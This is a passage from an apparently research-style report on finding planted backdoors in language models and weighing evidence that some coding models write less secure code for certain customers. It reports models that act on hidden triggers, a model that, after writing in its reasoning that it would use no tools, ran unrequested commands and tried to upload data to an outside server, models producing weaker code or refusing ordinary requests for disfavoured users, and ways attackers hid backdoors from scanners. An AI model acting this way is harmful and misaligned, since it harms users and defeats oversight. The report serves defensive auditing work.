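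The perfect score in April 2024 calls for even more caution because it rests on 12 models whose backdoors were unusually easy to find. Many paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the poisoned training data repeated the phrase so often that the model's output revealed it. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever a prompt ended in "mercury".

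The evaluators took the four scanners that had perfect scores and also ran them on 12 backdoored models whose triggers worked less reliably. The scanners' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker might well accept an unreliable trigger. If a backdoor left out an access check in only a third of the programs that mentioned a certain payment library, it would still create many vulnerabilities.

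In October 2024, none of the programme's scanners did much better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The October result supports this conclusion for the programme's own scanners, but the conclusion is too broad as a general claim. The programme held only two detection rounds for language models, and a scanner doesn't have to search every possible input if something in the model narrows the search.

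Combinations of scanners from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, which suggests that the teams' methods missed different flaws. This is encouraging for buyers who want several layers of defence, but the advantage was not consistent on the third set of models.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

TrojAI's scanners raised many false alarms, but some of these pointed to real weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" because an attacker who discovers one can use it much like a planted trigger.

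In one example, a model sorted satellite images into about 60 types of site. Its error rate on military facilities differed sharply for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning, though nobody had trained it to behave differently at that hour.

Natural trojans can look very similar to planted ones. Some clean object detectors had patches that changed the model's answer more than half the time. When the Purdue team's scanner reconstructed a planted trigger, the reconstruction often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. The success rate alone couldn't separate the two, so the team also had to use the model's confidence in its answers.

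NIST tried to make its clean test models accurate and resistant to small manipulations of their inputs, so that scanners would not just pick out badly trained models. A buyer can't expect every maker to take the same care, so false alarms may be more common on real models than on NIST's test models.

An alarm therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted a flaw. The weaker code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote on politically sensitive topics could also come from a natural trojan. The difference may hardly matter for the payments company's security, because customers' records are equally exposed in both cases. But it matters a great deal to a certifier who has to say whether the maker acted dishonestly, and to a maker accused of it.

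### Repairing a backdoored model

If a scanner finds a backdoor, the company might prefer to remove it and keep the model. TrojAI scored such repairs by multiplying the share of the trigger's success rate that the repair eliminated by the share of the model's performance that it preserved. For example, a repair that cut a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 72% would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

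For image classifiers, a method that corrects the model's internal activity by comparing it with 300 reference images scored at least 0.94. Scores were much lower for language models, where the best on a leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce was 0.52. After that repair, the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another method brought this down to 41% but also reduced the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, to 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

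Reese and colleagues describe the complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. Even when a repair appears to work, the defender can't be sure that nothing remains. A company that finds a backdoor in a language model should therefore choose another model if it can.

### Extracting the poisoned examples

Language models memorise some of their training text. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues presented in 2026, uses this to narrow the search for triggers. It first gets the model to generate text in ways that tend to reproduce memorised training examples, which may include poisoned ones. It then tests phrases from that text as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to cause distinctive changes in the model's output probabilities and its attention heads, the parts of the network that determine how much each earlier token influences the next.

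The scanner works without being given the trigger or the harmful behaviour. According to Khilar, it tried 510 settings for generating text and detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%), with no false positives. With only 41 models, the true detection rate could be from about 74% to 96%. This is still far better than any scanner did in TrojAI's October 2024 round, although the models were different.

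The scanner works by extracting poisoned training examples, so it depends on the model having memorised them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The scanner also doesn't help when a maker writes a backdoor directly into the parameters, because there is then no poisoned text to extract.

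### When the true trigger is on the list

*ToxScreen* tested whether a defender could recover triggers from its roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, write in a hostile tone or disparage a particular person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027 and requests written in Gen-Z slang.

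The defender could read the model's parameters and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean version of the model and couldn't be sure it had a backdoor. The payments company is in a similar position, since it fears missing access checks but doesn't know what would cause them.

Three search methods that use gradients, as trigger inversion does, never recovered a trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings of text that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. According to Khilar, such searches also did poorly in an earlier competition, recovering about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as guessing sentences at random would.

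A much simpler method made the true trigger stand out wherever the backdoor was effective. The researchers added the trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour.

This shows that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender has to get the trigger onto the list without knowing it. One of the models that Khilar studied has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given token only 16% of the time. Trying every token on 150 prompts would take about 23 million responses, which a well-funded auditor could manage. Trying every pair of tokens would take more than 3 trillion, and many triggers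 are longer than two tokens.

A company that can guess what an attacker would choose has much better odds of finding a planted flaw. The payments company could list the 1,000 software libraries, competitors and countries that matter most to its business. Testing each with 150 prompts would mean generating and automatically checking 150,000 pieces of code. The company would also need a reliable automatic test for a missing access check.

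Some of the backdoored models in *ToxScreen* also became easy to jailbreak in general. This is a useful warning sign even if the defender never finds the trigger, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a flaw, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety training.

### Comparing a model with its base

If the company has both a fine-tuned model and the public one it came from, it can subtract one set of parameters from the other and examine only what the fine-tuning changed.

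When fine-tuning teaches a model to react to a certain word, it changes the early layers that process that word. Khilar used this to read triggers from the parameters without running the suspect model. The method ranks each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes affect it.

Simply ranking tokens by score is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore made several clean fine-tuned versions and measured how far each token's score in the suspect model exceeded its average in the clean ones. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152.

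The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. Khilar considers this a practical example of Kaneko's theorem that a defender can learn any trigger rule an attacker can install through poisoned data. A related detection test flagged none of six clean models.

Khilar then beat the method with two attacks. In the first, the poisoned training left a larger block of early layers unchanged, and Khilar afterwards filled that block with random changes of a normal size. In the second, the training included a penalty for a high score on Khilar's test. Both attacks hid the trigger in every model, and in both the backdoor could still work every time. With the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places that the method reads, so a better way of combining the readings might recover it.

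The models were tiny by current standards, with well under a billion parameters, and the task was artificial. When Khilar restored all the scanned parameters to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the changes that reveal a trigger are apparently not what makes the backdoor work. A company could use the method to find a trigger but not to repair the model.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of identifying what fine-tuning changed in a 4-billion-parameter model. Depending on the method, the comparison is between the model's parameters, its internal activity on ordinary text, or its output probabilities before and after fine-tuning. Each method produces lists of words that should describe the change. For example, if a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

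The best method compares a model's parameters with those of its base model to find the main directions in which each layer has changed. It then uses the base model to estimate which words those directions would make more likely. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the backdoor's behaviour appeared in the top ten.

Petrowitsch and colleagues had to know the right word in advance to calculate this score, and they don't present the method as a complete detector. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to read the lists and notice that something was wrong. That might be easy if a politician's name kept appearing. It is much less clear which word would reveal a model that sometimes omits an access check, since words like "user" and "permission" are expected in any coding model.

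Attackers can evade these scans too. Training a backdoored model to match its base closely on prompts without the trigger hid the backdoors from methods that compare outputs or internal activity, but the best parameter method still found them. Rearranging the model's internal units hid the backdoors from that parameter method, but the other methods still found them. No single method withstood both evasions, so an auditor would need at least two methods, and an attacker could try to combine the evasions.

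Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers. A method that looks for triggers ranked the phrase just as high in these harmless models, because fine-tuning had taught them to read it too. A company's internal project name could also rank high if it appeared throughout the fine-tuning data. The auditor therefore has to try each candidate phrase and see what the model does.

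All these comparisons need a base model that the auditor trusts. They could help Cursor's customers find out what Cursor changed when it turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, if both models' files were available. But a flaw already in Kimi K2.5 would not show up, because both models would have it. A buyer who suspects the original maker usually has no earlier clean version to compare the model with.

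Haselhorst and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training another public model, which can come from a different family, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the imitator learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a new set of prompts and checks where their internal activity differs most.

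In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference was about 200 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. It was nearly 4 standard deviations above average on prompts that came close to the trigger without setting it off, so an auditor could get a hint without guessing the trigger exactly. Across eight backdoors, the trigger prompts were between 7 and 205 standard deviations above average. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a backdoored model to resist the method, but the training worked only when it also weakened the backdoor.

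This is probably the most promising approach for a buyer without a base model, though it has the same gap as the list in *ToxScreen*, because the test prompts have to come near the trigger. An AI model wrote most of the 5,180 prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups because those prompts were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would include similar ones. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is a random string of characters or an obscure payment library.

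### What a clean scan is worth

If the payments company scans a model and finds nothing, how much safer it should feel depends partly on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. For illustration, suppose 1% of the models on offer have a backdoor and a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's did.

If 100 out of 10,000 models had a backdoor, the scanner would catch 88 and miss 12. If it never flagged a clean model, all 9,900 clean models would also pass, so 12 of the 9,912 models that passed would have a backdoor. A pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%.

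False alarms hardly affect this figure, but they greatly affect how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose the testers had scanned 13 clean models without a false alarm. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, because a scanner with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 13. At 21%, it would flag 2,079 of the 9,900 clean models along with the 88 backdoored ones. Only 4% of its alarms would be correct, while the chance of a backdoor after a pass would be about 0.15%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the testers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and Khilar had six.

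The 0.12% is also correct only if the scanner is equally good at finding every kind of backdoor. Suppose half of the 100 backdoors were of a kind it can't detect, such as a subtle coding flaw with no fixed output. The scanner would miss all 50 of those and 6 of the others. The chance that a model that passed had a backdoor would then be 0.56%, more than half of what it was before the scan.

An attacker can make this worse by downloading a published scanner, running it on a backdoored model and adjusting the model until it passes, much as Khilar did with the penalty. A pass would then barely lower the chance that a model came from such an attacker. A certifier could keep its scanner private, as NIST did with its test models, but model makers would still learn a little about it from every result it published.

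A certificate based on a scan should therefore name the scanner and its version, the kinds of backdoor its testers planted, and how many of each kind it found. If none of the planted backdoors resembled a missing access check, the payments company should give the scan little weight for that flaw.

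## Studies of released models that write weaker code for some users

Since November 2025, three firms have reported that Chinese coding models write less secure code when the prompt names certain customers or places. Their evidence varies a lot in quality, and an attempt to replicate the first result failed. Unlike researchers who planted flaws in experiments, a tester who finds odd behavior in a released model also has to work out where it came from, and perhaps only the maker knows.

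### Political topics and DeepSeek-R1

The first report was CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, which sells security software, ran the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 itself, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could have affected the answers. It wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each prompt began by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and CrowdStrike added a phrase about the customer that was irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of this opening and collected five responses to each task under each version, or 250 responses per version and 30,250 in total.

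The responses were vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more vulnerable programs out of 250. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned.

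One published example is close to the payments company's own work. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a secure PHP program when asked for code to handle PayPal transactions. When the request was for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote passwords or keys directly into the code and read users' data in an unsafe way. The code wasn't valid PHP, but the model still said it followed PayPal's best practices.

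In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur group, with a sign-up form and a panel for managing accounts. The site worked, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. Sites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. This comparison is less informative than the main experiment because the Uyghur prompt contained several sensitive phrases at once.

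An AI judge rated the security of every response on a scale from 1 to 5. To check the judge, a person rated 85 responses chosen at random, and the judge's ratings were correct for about 91% of them. With a sample this small, the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

Random errors by the judge can't explain the gap, since they make two groups look more alike. If the judge mislabelled 9% of secure programs and 9% of vulnerable ones, the true rates behind 19% and 27.2% would be about 12% and 22%. Errors that depend on the customer are a bigger worry. A program for a Tibetan customer may mention Tibet in a comment or page title, and the judge may then rate it more harshly. The human check could not have revealed this, because it had only 85 samples for 121 versions.

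### The failed replication

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes four ways that Kroiz and Singh, two researchers in an AI safety training programme, tried to reproduce the effect. They first copied CrowdStrike's approach on a smaller scale, with 20 tasks, five responses to each, two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control. An AI judge again scored the responses from 1 to 5, and they saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

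They then had the judge answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an attacker could slip commands into a database query. They also tested whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general. Finally, they ran both triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that uses a code scanner instead of an AI judge to find flaws. They found no noticeable difference in any of these tests either. DeepSeek-R1 began to refuse the general programming problems only when the prompt described the customer as affiliated with a Falun Gong terrorist group.

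In the first attempt, the judge rated 85% of the control responses as vulnerable, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test of the same model. Kroiz and Singh suggested that their tasks might have been too hard or their instructions to the judge might have been poor. A reader who went through the responses thought the code really was that insecure. Either way, the choice of tasks and judge seems to have changed the measured rate by 66 percentage points, eight times as much as mentioning Tibet did.

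A baseline of 85% also leaves little room for a trigger to increase the rate of vulnerabilities. If a trigger multiplied the odds of a vulnerability by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's Tibet example, the rate would rise only from 85% to 90%. Kroiz and Singh acknowledged these problems. They had no background in security, and CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

### How many responses a test needs

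Whether the failed replication counts against CrowdStrike depends on how likely it was to succeed if CrowdStrike was right. Suppose the true vulnerability rates are p₁ and p₂, and a tester collects n independent responses for each. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

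The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For rates of 19% and 27.2%, n is about 410 responses. The table gives the chance of detecting that difference for other values of n.

| Responses per group | Where the number comes from | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | First attempt at replication | 28% |
| 250 | CrowdStrike, for each version of the prompt | 59% |
| 282 | Replication with CyberSecEval 4 | 64% |
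| 410 | Sample needed for 80% | 80% |

The first attempt would therefore usually have failed even if CrowdStrike's numbers were right. With the 85% baseline, it had about a 19% chance of detecting a rise to 90%. The attempt with CyberSecEval 4 is better evidence against the effect, but it would not be surprising if it had missed a real one, and code scanners overlook many flaws.

The same arithmetic weakens CrowdStrike's headline example, which concerns Tibet. Taken alone, a difference between 19% and 27.2% with 250 responses in each group has a p-value of about 0.03, meaning chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time if the phrase had no effect. But CrowdStrike tested about 120 phrases. If none of them had any effect, we would expect around six to have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The standard correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons,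 which gives about 0.0004, and the p-value for the Tibet example is far above that.

Picking a striking example also exaggerates the size of the effect. If 120 harmless phrases all had a true rate of 19%, the worst would typically score about 25% by luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the Tibet effect after correcting for 120 comparisons, a tester would need about 1,000 responses per phrase, four times as many as CrowdStrike collected.

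CrowdStrike's better argument is the pattern of results. If the differences were due to chance alone, we wouldn't expect them to single out Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong from a list that also included retailers, hospitals and car companies. CrowdStrike could also combine all its prompts that mention Tibet, which would give it many more than 250 responses. It may well have done this, and it states that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't name the test, give the combined rates or mention a correction for multiple comparisons.

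Five responses to the same task are also not independent. If the model always got some tasks right and always got the others wrong, the second to fifth responses would add no information. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With five responses per task and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 250 responses measure the average rate about as well as 83 independent ones.

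Some of this loss disappears when both groups contain the same tasks, because a hard task is hard with or without the trigger. The right analysis would calculate the difference between the two rates for each task and test whether the 50 differences average more than zero. That requires results for each task, but CrowdStrike gives only totals.

### American government customers

Booz Allen, a contractor that sells AI evaluation and technology services to the US government, tested five models in May 2026. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared the code each model wrote for an unspecified customer with the code it wrote for a US government agency. The company also asked the models to build tools for US agencies on subjects politically sensitive in China, such as a platform for Chinese whistleblowers. The table shows the changes in vulnerability score and the refusal rates for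 the sensitive tasks, as listed in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer | Refusals on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code. The differences among the Chinese models are larger than any national pattern, although Booz Allen's headline is about Chinese models. Kimi's code did not get worse for the government customer, and Help Net Security notes that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude.

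The technical appendix mentions 3,389 runs, of which Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. The appendix attributes the gap to refusals. But the five models refused an average of about 35% of the time even on the sensitive tasks, so refusals alone don't easily explain why 70% of the runs went unscored. Some of the unscored runs were probably audits of existing code, which produce no new program to score.

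Missing runs can by themselves create a gap between users' scores. Suppose a model refused most of a government agency's simple requests and accepted the complicated ones. The agency's average score would get worse, because complicated programs have more flaws, even if each program it received was no worse than what another customer would have received for the same request.

The sample was also small. If the 1,016 programs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each combination had seven or eight programs, covering several different tasks. Booz Allen doesn't report a margin of error or the number of programs behind each percentage. Changes of 5% and 20% could easily be noise. The 130% change for Qwen3-Coder is harder to dismiss, although a few very bad programs could have a large effect on it.

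The results also depend on how Booz Allen calculated the vulnerability score, which it doesn't explain. If the score counts flaws, longer programs will tend to get worse scores, and a model may write a longer program for a federal agency than when no user is specified.

In some of the experiments, the descriptions of the customer differed in more than nationality. The neutral version described the model only as a senior software engineer. The American version had it working for a defence contractor, cited government security standards and mentioned the team's pride in hardened code. Any difference in results between the two could come from the customer, the security instructions or the extra length. Comparing a telecoms engineer working to American standards with one working to Chinese standards is fairer, because their descriptions are nearly the same.

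To test whether the models refused requests about American agencies in general, Booz Allen gave them matching requests about China and Russia. The appendix says every Chinese model refused the China version and complied with the Russia version "in all cases". This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 8% refusal rate.

### A stricter test with working exploits

Hirundo, an AI company, tested the programs by attacking them instead of using an AI judge. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company gave a small version of Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion parameters, one task from BaxBench, the benchmark that runs server programs and attacks them. The task was to build a service where users sign up, log in and store a private secret. The model built it 190 times for each customer, and only the phrase naming the customer changed in the prompt.

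The app was 19% more likely to be hackable when it was for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. An app counted as hackable if at least one of BaxBench's attacks worked. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets, the kind of flaw the payments company fears.

Hirundo then added a security instruction to the prompt and built 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 for two neutral customers. The US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable.

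These percentages are all relative, so their statistical significance depends on the underlying rates. With 190 apps in each group, a 19% gap could be a rise from 50% to 59.5%, which would have a p-value of about 0.06, or a rise from 70% to 83.3%, which would have a p-value of about 0.002. The figure for the security instruction also depends on the underlying rates, and it is based on fewer apps.

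The three headline results also use different measures. One compares the US contractor with a Chinese one, another compares it with neutral customers, and the Hong Kong result covers leaks rather than all successful attacks. If the neutral customers count as one, the customers can be paired in six ways. With two kinds of flaw, Hirundo had twelve possible comparisons even before it added the security instruction. A gap between the American and Chinese contractors could also mean that the model writes unusually secure code for the Chinese one.

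CrowdStrike ran many tasks a few times each, while Hirundo ran one task many times. Hirundo's result is therefore more precise for this app but provides no evidence about other kinds of software. Hirundo also counted every app that let users sign up and log in, including apps that would have failed BaxBench's full functional test and that a developer might have thrown away.

Hirundo sells a process it calls Westernization, which changes a model's parameters to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When Hirundo applied this process to the model, all three gaps disappeared. The altered model still built working apps as often as the original on ten other tasks.

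Hirundo's new evidence is that a change aimed at political answers also affected the security of code. Luria concludes that Hirundo has proved that the vulnerability is in the model's weights, but this was already clear, because Hirundo ran the model on its own, and everything such a model does comes from its weights and its prompt. To show that removing the political alignment was what mattered, Hirundo would need to make an equally large but politically irrelevant change to the same model and check that the gaps remained. Because Hirundo sells the fix, an outside team would also need to repeat the test.

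### An upload to Beijing

In October 2026, a different incident raised the same question of intent. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, described it in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

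According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Cohere put the rate of this behavior at fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced an ordinary detection rule. The re-run is almost worthless as evidence because a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000.

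Three days later, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Check Point gave the model its own upload command, cut off just before the destination, and had the model complete it 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the completions contained 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A backdoor that sent data to one fixed address should have produced that address repeatedly.

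Check Point also found that swapping the order of two file-transfer programs earlier in the command changed how likely the model was to make a network request. That looks more like a model continuing a familiar pattern than carrying out a plan. Cohere's replays also fit this reading. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in 23% to 36% of them, the model requested an address that cloud servers use to look up information about themselves. Such a request is dangerous because the information can include passwords, but it sends nothing to Alibaba.

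However, the replays all start after the model has begun a command, so, as Wes points out, they can't measure how often an ordinary request leads to an unrequested upload. They would also miss a trigger that affects whether the model starts an upload but not where it sends the data. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Researchers TechCrunch consulted thought a quirk of training was more likely, and the varied destinations support that view.

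Whoever is right, the payments company can prevent such uploads by restricting the model's network access, but that does nothing about weaker code.

### Where the weaker code could come from

Measurement error is a serious possible explanation for the DeepSeek-R1 results. CrowdStrike's best-known comparison would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of phrases it tried, and nobody has published a successful replication with the same model. The evidence is stronger for Qwen3-Coder, because Booz Allen and Hirundo used different methods and both found weaker code for American government or defence customers. They reported effects of 130% and 19%, which are too far apart for either to be a safe estimate.

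If the effect is real, it could be a natural weakness, like the unplanted shortcuts that backdoor scanners sometimes find. A model learns from its training data which kinds of code appear with which kinds of text. If prompts about activist groups resemble pages written by volunteers, the model may produce the kind of code that volunteers write, even if nobody trained it on politics. This explanation works less well for a defence contractor, whose code ought to resemble professional work.

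CrowdStrike favours political training as the explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the models show direct evidence of the resulting training. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike was running the downloaded model without any filter, so the refusal must have come from the model's parameters.

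CrowdStrike suggests that this training taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that the association then spread to its code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. CrowdStrike proposes that the effect here ran the other way, from political hostility to insecure code.

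Another CrowdStrike result fits this account. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing model on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and it often showed more extreme biases than R1. A general attitude could easily pass from one model to another through ordinary answers, but a planted flaw with a narrow trigger would be less likely to, unless the trigger appeared in the prompts that produced those answers.

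Booz Allen's figures fit less well with the idea that political training makes code worse. If it did, we might expect the models that refuse most often to write the worst code for American agencies. MiniMax refused 80% of the sensitive tasks, but its vulnerability score rose by only 20%. Kimi refused 32%, and its score did not rise. Four models with noisy scores aren't enough to answer the question, and refusal rates may be a poor measure of how political training affects code.

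The evidence for deliberate planting is weaker still, at least in DeepSeek-R1. An attacker would want working programs with a flaw they could exploit, but CrowdStrike found a mixture of flaws, including code that could not run. A 45% refusal rate also attracts attention, which an attacker would want to avoid. The target makes little sense either, because an industrial control system in Tibet would probably belong to a Chinese operator, and weakening it would mostly harm China. A learned association between the word "Tibet" and bad code could weaken the program regardless of who operated the system.

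It is easier to see who would benefit from a gap between American and Chinese defence contractors. A small statistical increase in ordinary-looking flaws would also be easy to deny, and it could be valuable to a government able to search large amounts of foreign software for weaknesses. Luria describes the findings of CrowdStrike and Booz Allen as early evidence of backdoors, but CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code, and Booz Allen had no proof of intent. Hirundo's alteration doesn't settle whether the behaviour was deliberate, because removing a model's political concepts could disable either an accidental association or a planted rule that depended on them.

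Different experiments would test each explanation:

- **Measurement error:** an outside team could choose the phrases, tasks and analysis in advance, collect about 1,000 responses per phrase over many tasks, and count only working exploits. Anyone judging the code should not know who the customer was.
- **Natural weakness:** the same prompts could go to models from other countries, along with equally unusual phrases that have nothing to do with Chinese politics, such as a control system in Greenland. If those phrases had the same effect, politics would be a poor explanation.
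- **Political training:** the maker could test versions of the model that it saved before and after this training. Outsiders could train a clean model to give the same political answers, without showing it any insecure code, and see whether its code became weaker for the same customers.
- **Deliberate planting:** an investigator with the training data could look for examples that pair certain customers with insecure code, and then find out who put them there and why.

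A university or a government laboratory could do the first two. The last depends almost entirely on the maker's records. Even without those records, repeatedly finding the same flaw, useful to an attacker and present only for certain customers, would be strong evidence that someone planted it. Failing to find such a pattern would prove little, because a careful attacker could vary the flaws to look like accidents.

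### Why an ordinary benchmark misses the gap

Ordinary benchmark prompts describe the software to be written but not the customer, so Hirundo had to add customers to the BaxBench task before it could compare them. In CrowdStrike's test, DeepSeek-R1's vulnerability rate was 19% when the prompt mentioned no customer, and CrowdStrike considered it a very capable coding model.

Adding a few sensitive phrases to the benchmark would hardly help. If one prompt in 100 mentioned Tibet and the vulnerability rate on those prompts rose from 19% to 27.2%, the overall rate would rise only to 19.08%. No tester would notice this, so the score can't help anyone decide whether CrowdStrike's result came from an attacker, political training, a gap in the data or a measurement error.

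A tester can fix this by running the same tasks for different customers and comparing the results, instead of reporting one average. To look for a gap as large as the one in the Tibet example across 20 customers, correcting for the 20 comparisons, the tester would need about 780 programs for each customer and as many for a neutral one, or roughly 16,000 in all. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they will use it, because generic benchmarks are "not enough".

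The most important comparison the payments company could make is to run its test tasks with the instructions its developers really use, including its name and country, and again with those details removed. If it made only this comparison, about 410 programs of each kind would be enough, or somewhat more if many came from the same tasks. If the code was worse with the details included, the company could leave them out of its prompts, though an agent that reads the company's files would probably still find its name there.

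## Evidence about how a model was trained

A model's maker knows far more about how it was trained than a tester can learn from the finished file. The maker could share that knowledge as a signed statement, a log of the training run, a mathematical proof or the training data itself. If someone other than the maker could check it, the payments company would have evidence about planted flaws without having to guess a trigger.

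### Signatures and bills of materials

A buyer can rely on a published fingerprint only if it came from the maker, and a digital signature lets the buyer confirm this. The maker computes a fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed it and whether the files have changed since.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced a tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works on models of any size and format. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that signing and verifying take one command each, and that the buyer's command specifies whose signature to expect. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the tool, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting the standard.

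Signing a model costs almost nothing, but it proves little about how the model was trained. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says a signature confirms that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". This is too strong, because a maker could unknowingly sign a flawed model if an outsider had poisoned the training data. Google (2023) was more careful. It wrote that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model and recommended adding a signed record of how the maker built the model.

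A bill of materials is a list of what went into a product. SPDX and CycloneDX, the main formats for software, both have entries for AI models and datasets, where a maker can declare its training data, settings and known limitations. A program can check the list's format but not its truth, so a list that left out a dataset would still pass. The list is still useful after an incident. If researchers found poison in a public dataset, the company could look up which of its models were declared to use it. If the maker had signed the list, it would also be harder for the maker to deny having made a false statement.

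### Logging the training run

To go beyond the maker's word, someone has to check the training itself. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to do this without repeating all of it. One of their aims was to help the owner of a stolen model prove ownership, since only the real trainer would have the log. The method has four steps:

1. During training, the maker regularly saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, and records which data it used between checkpoints.
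2. A verifier receives the log and chooses some of the segments between checkpoints.
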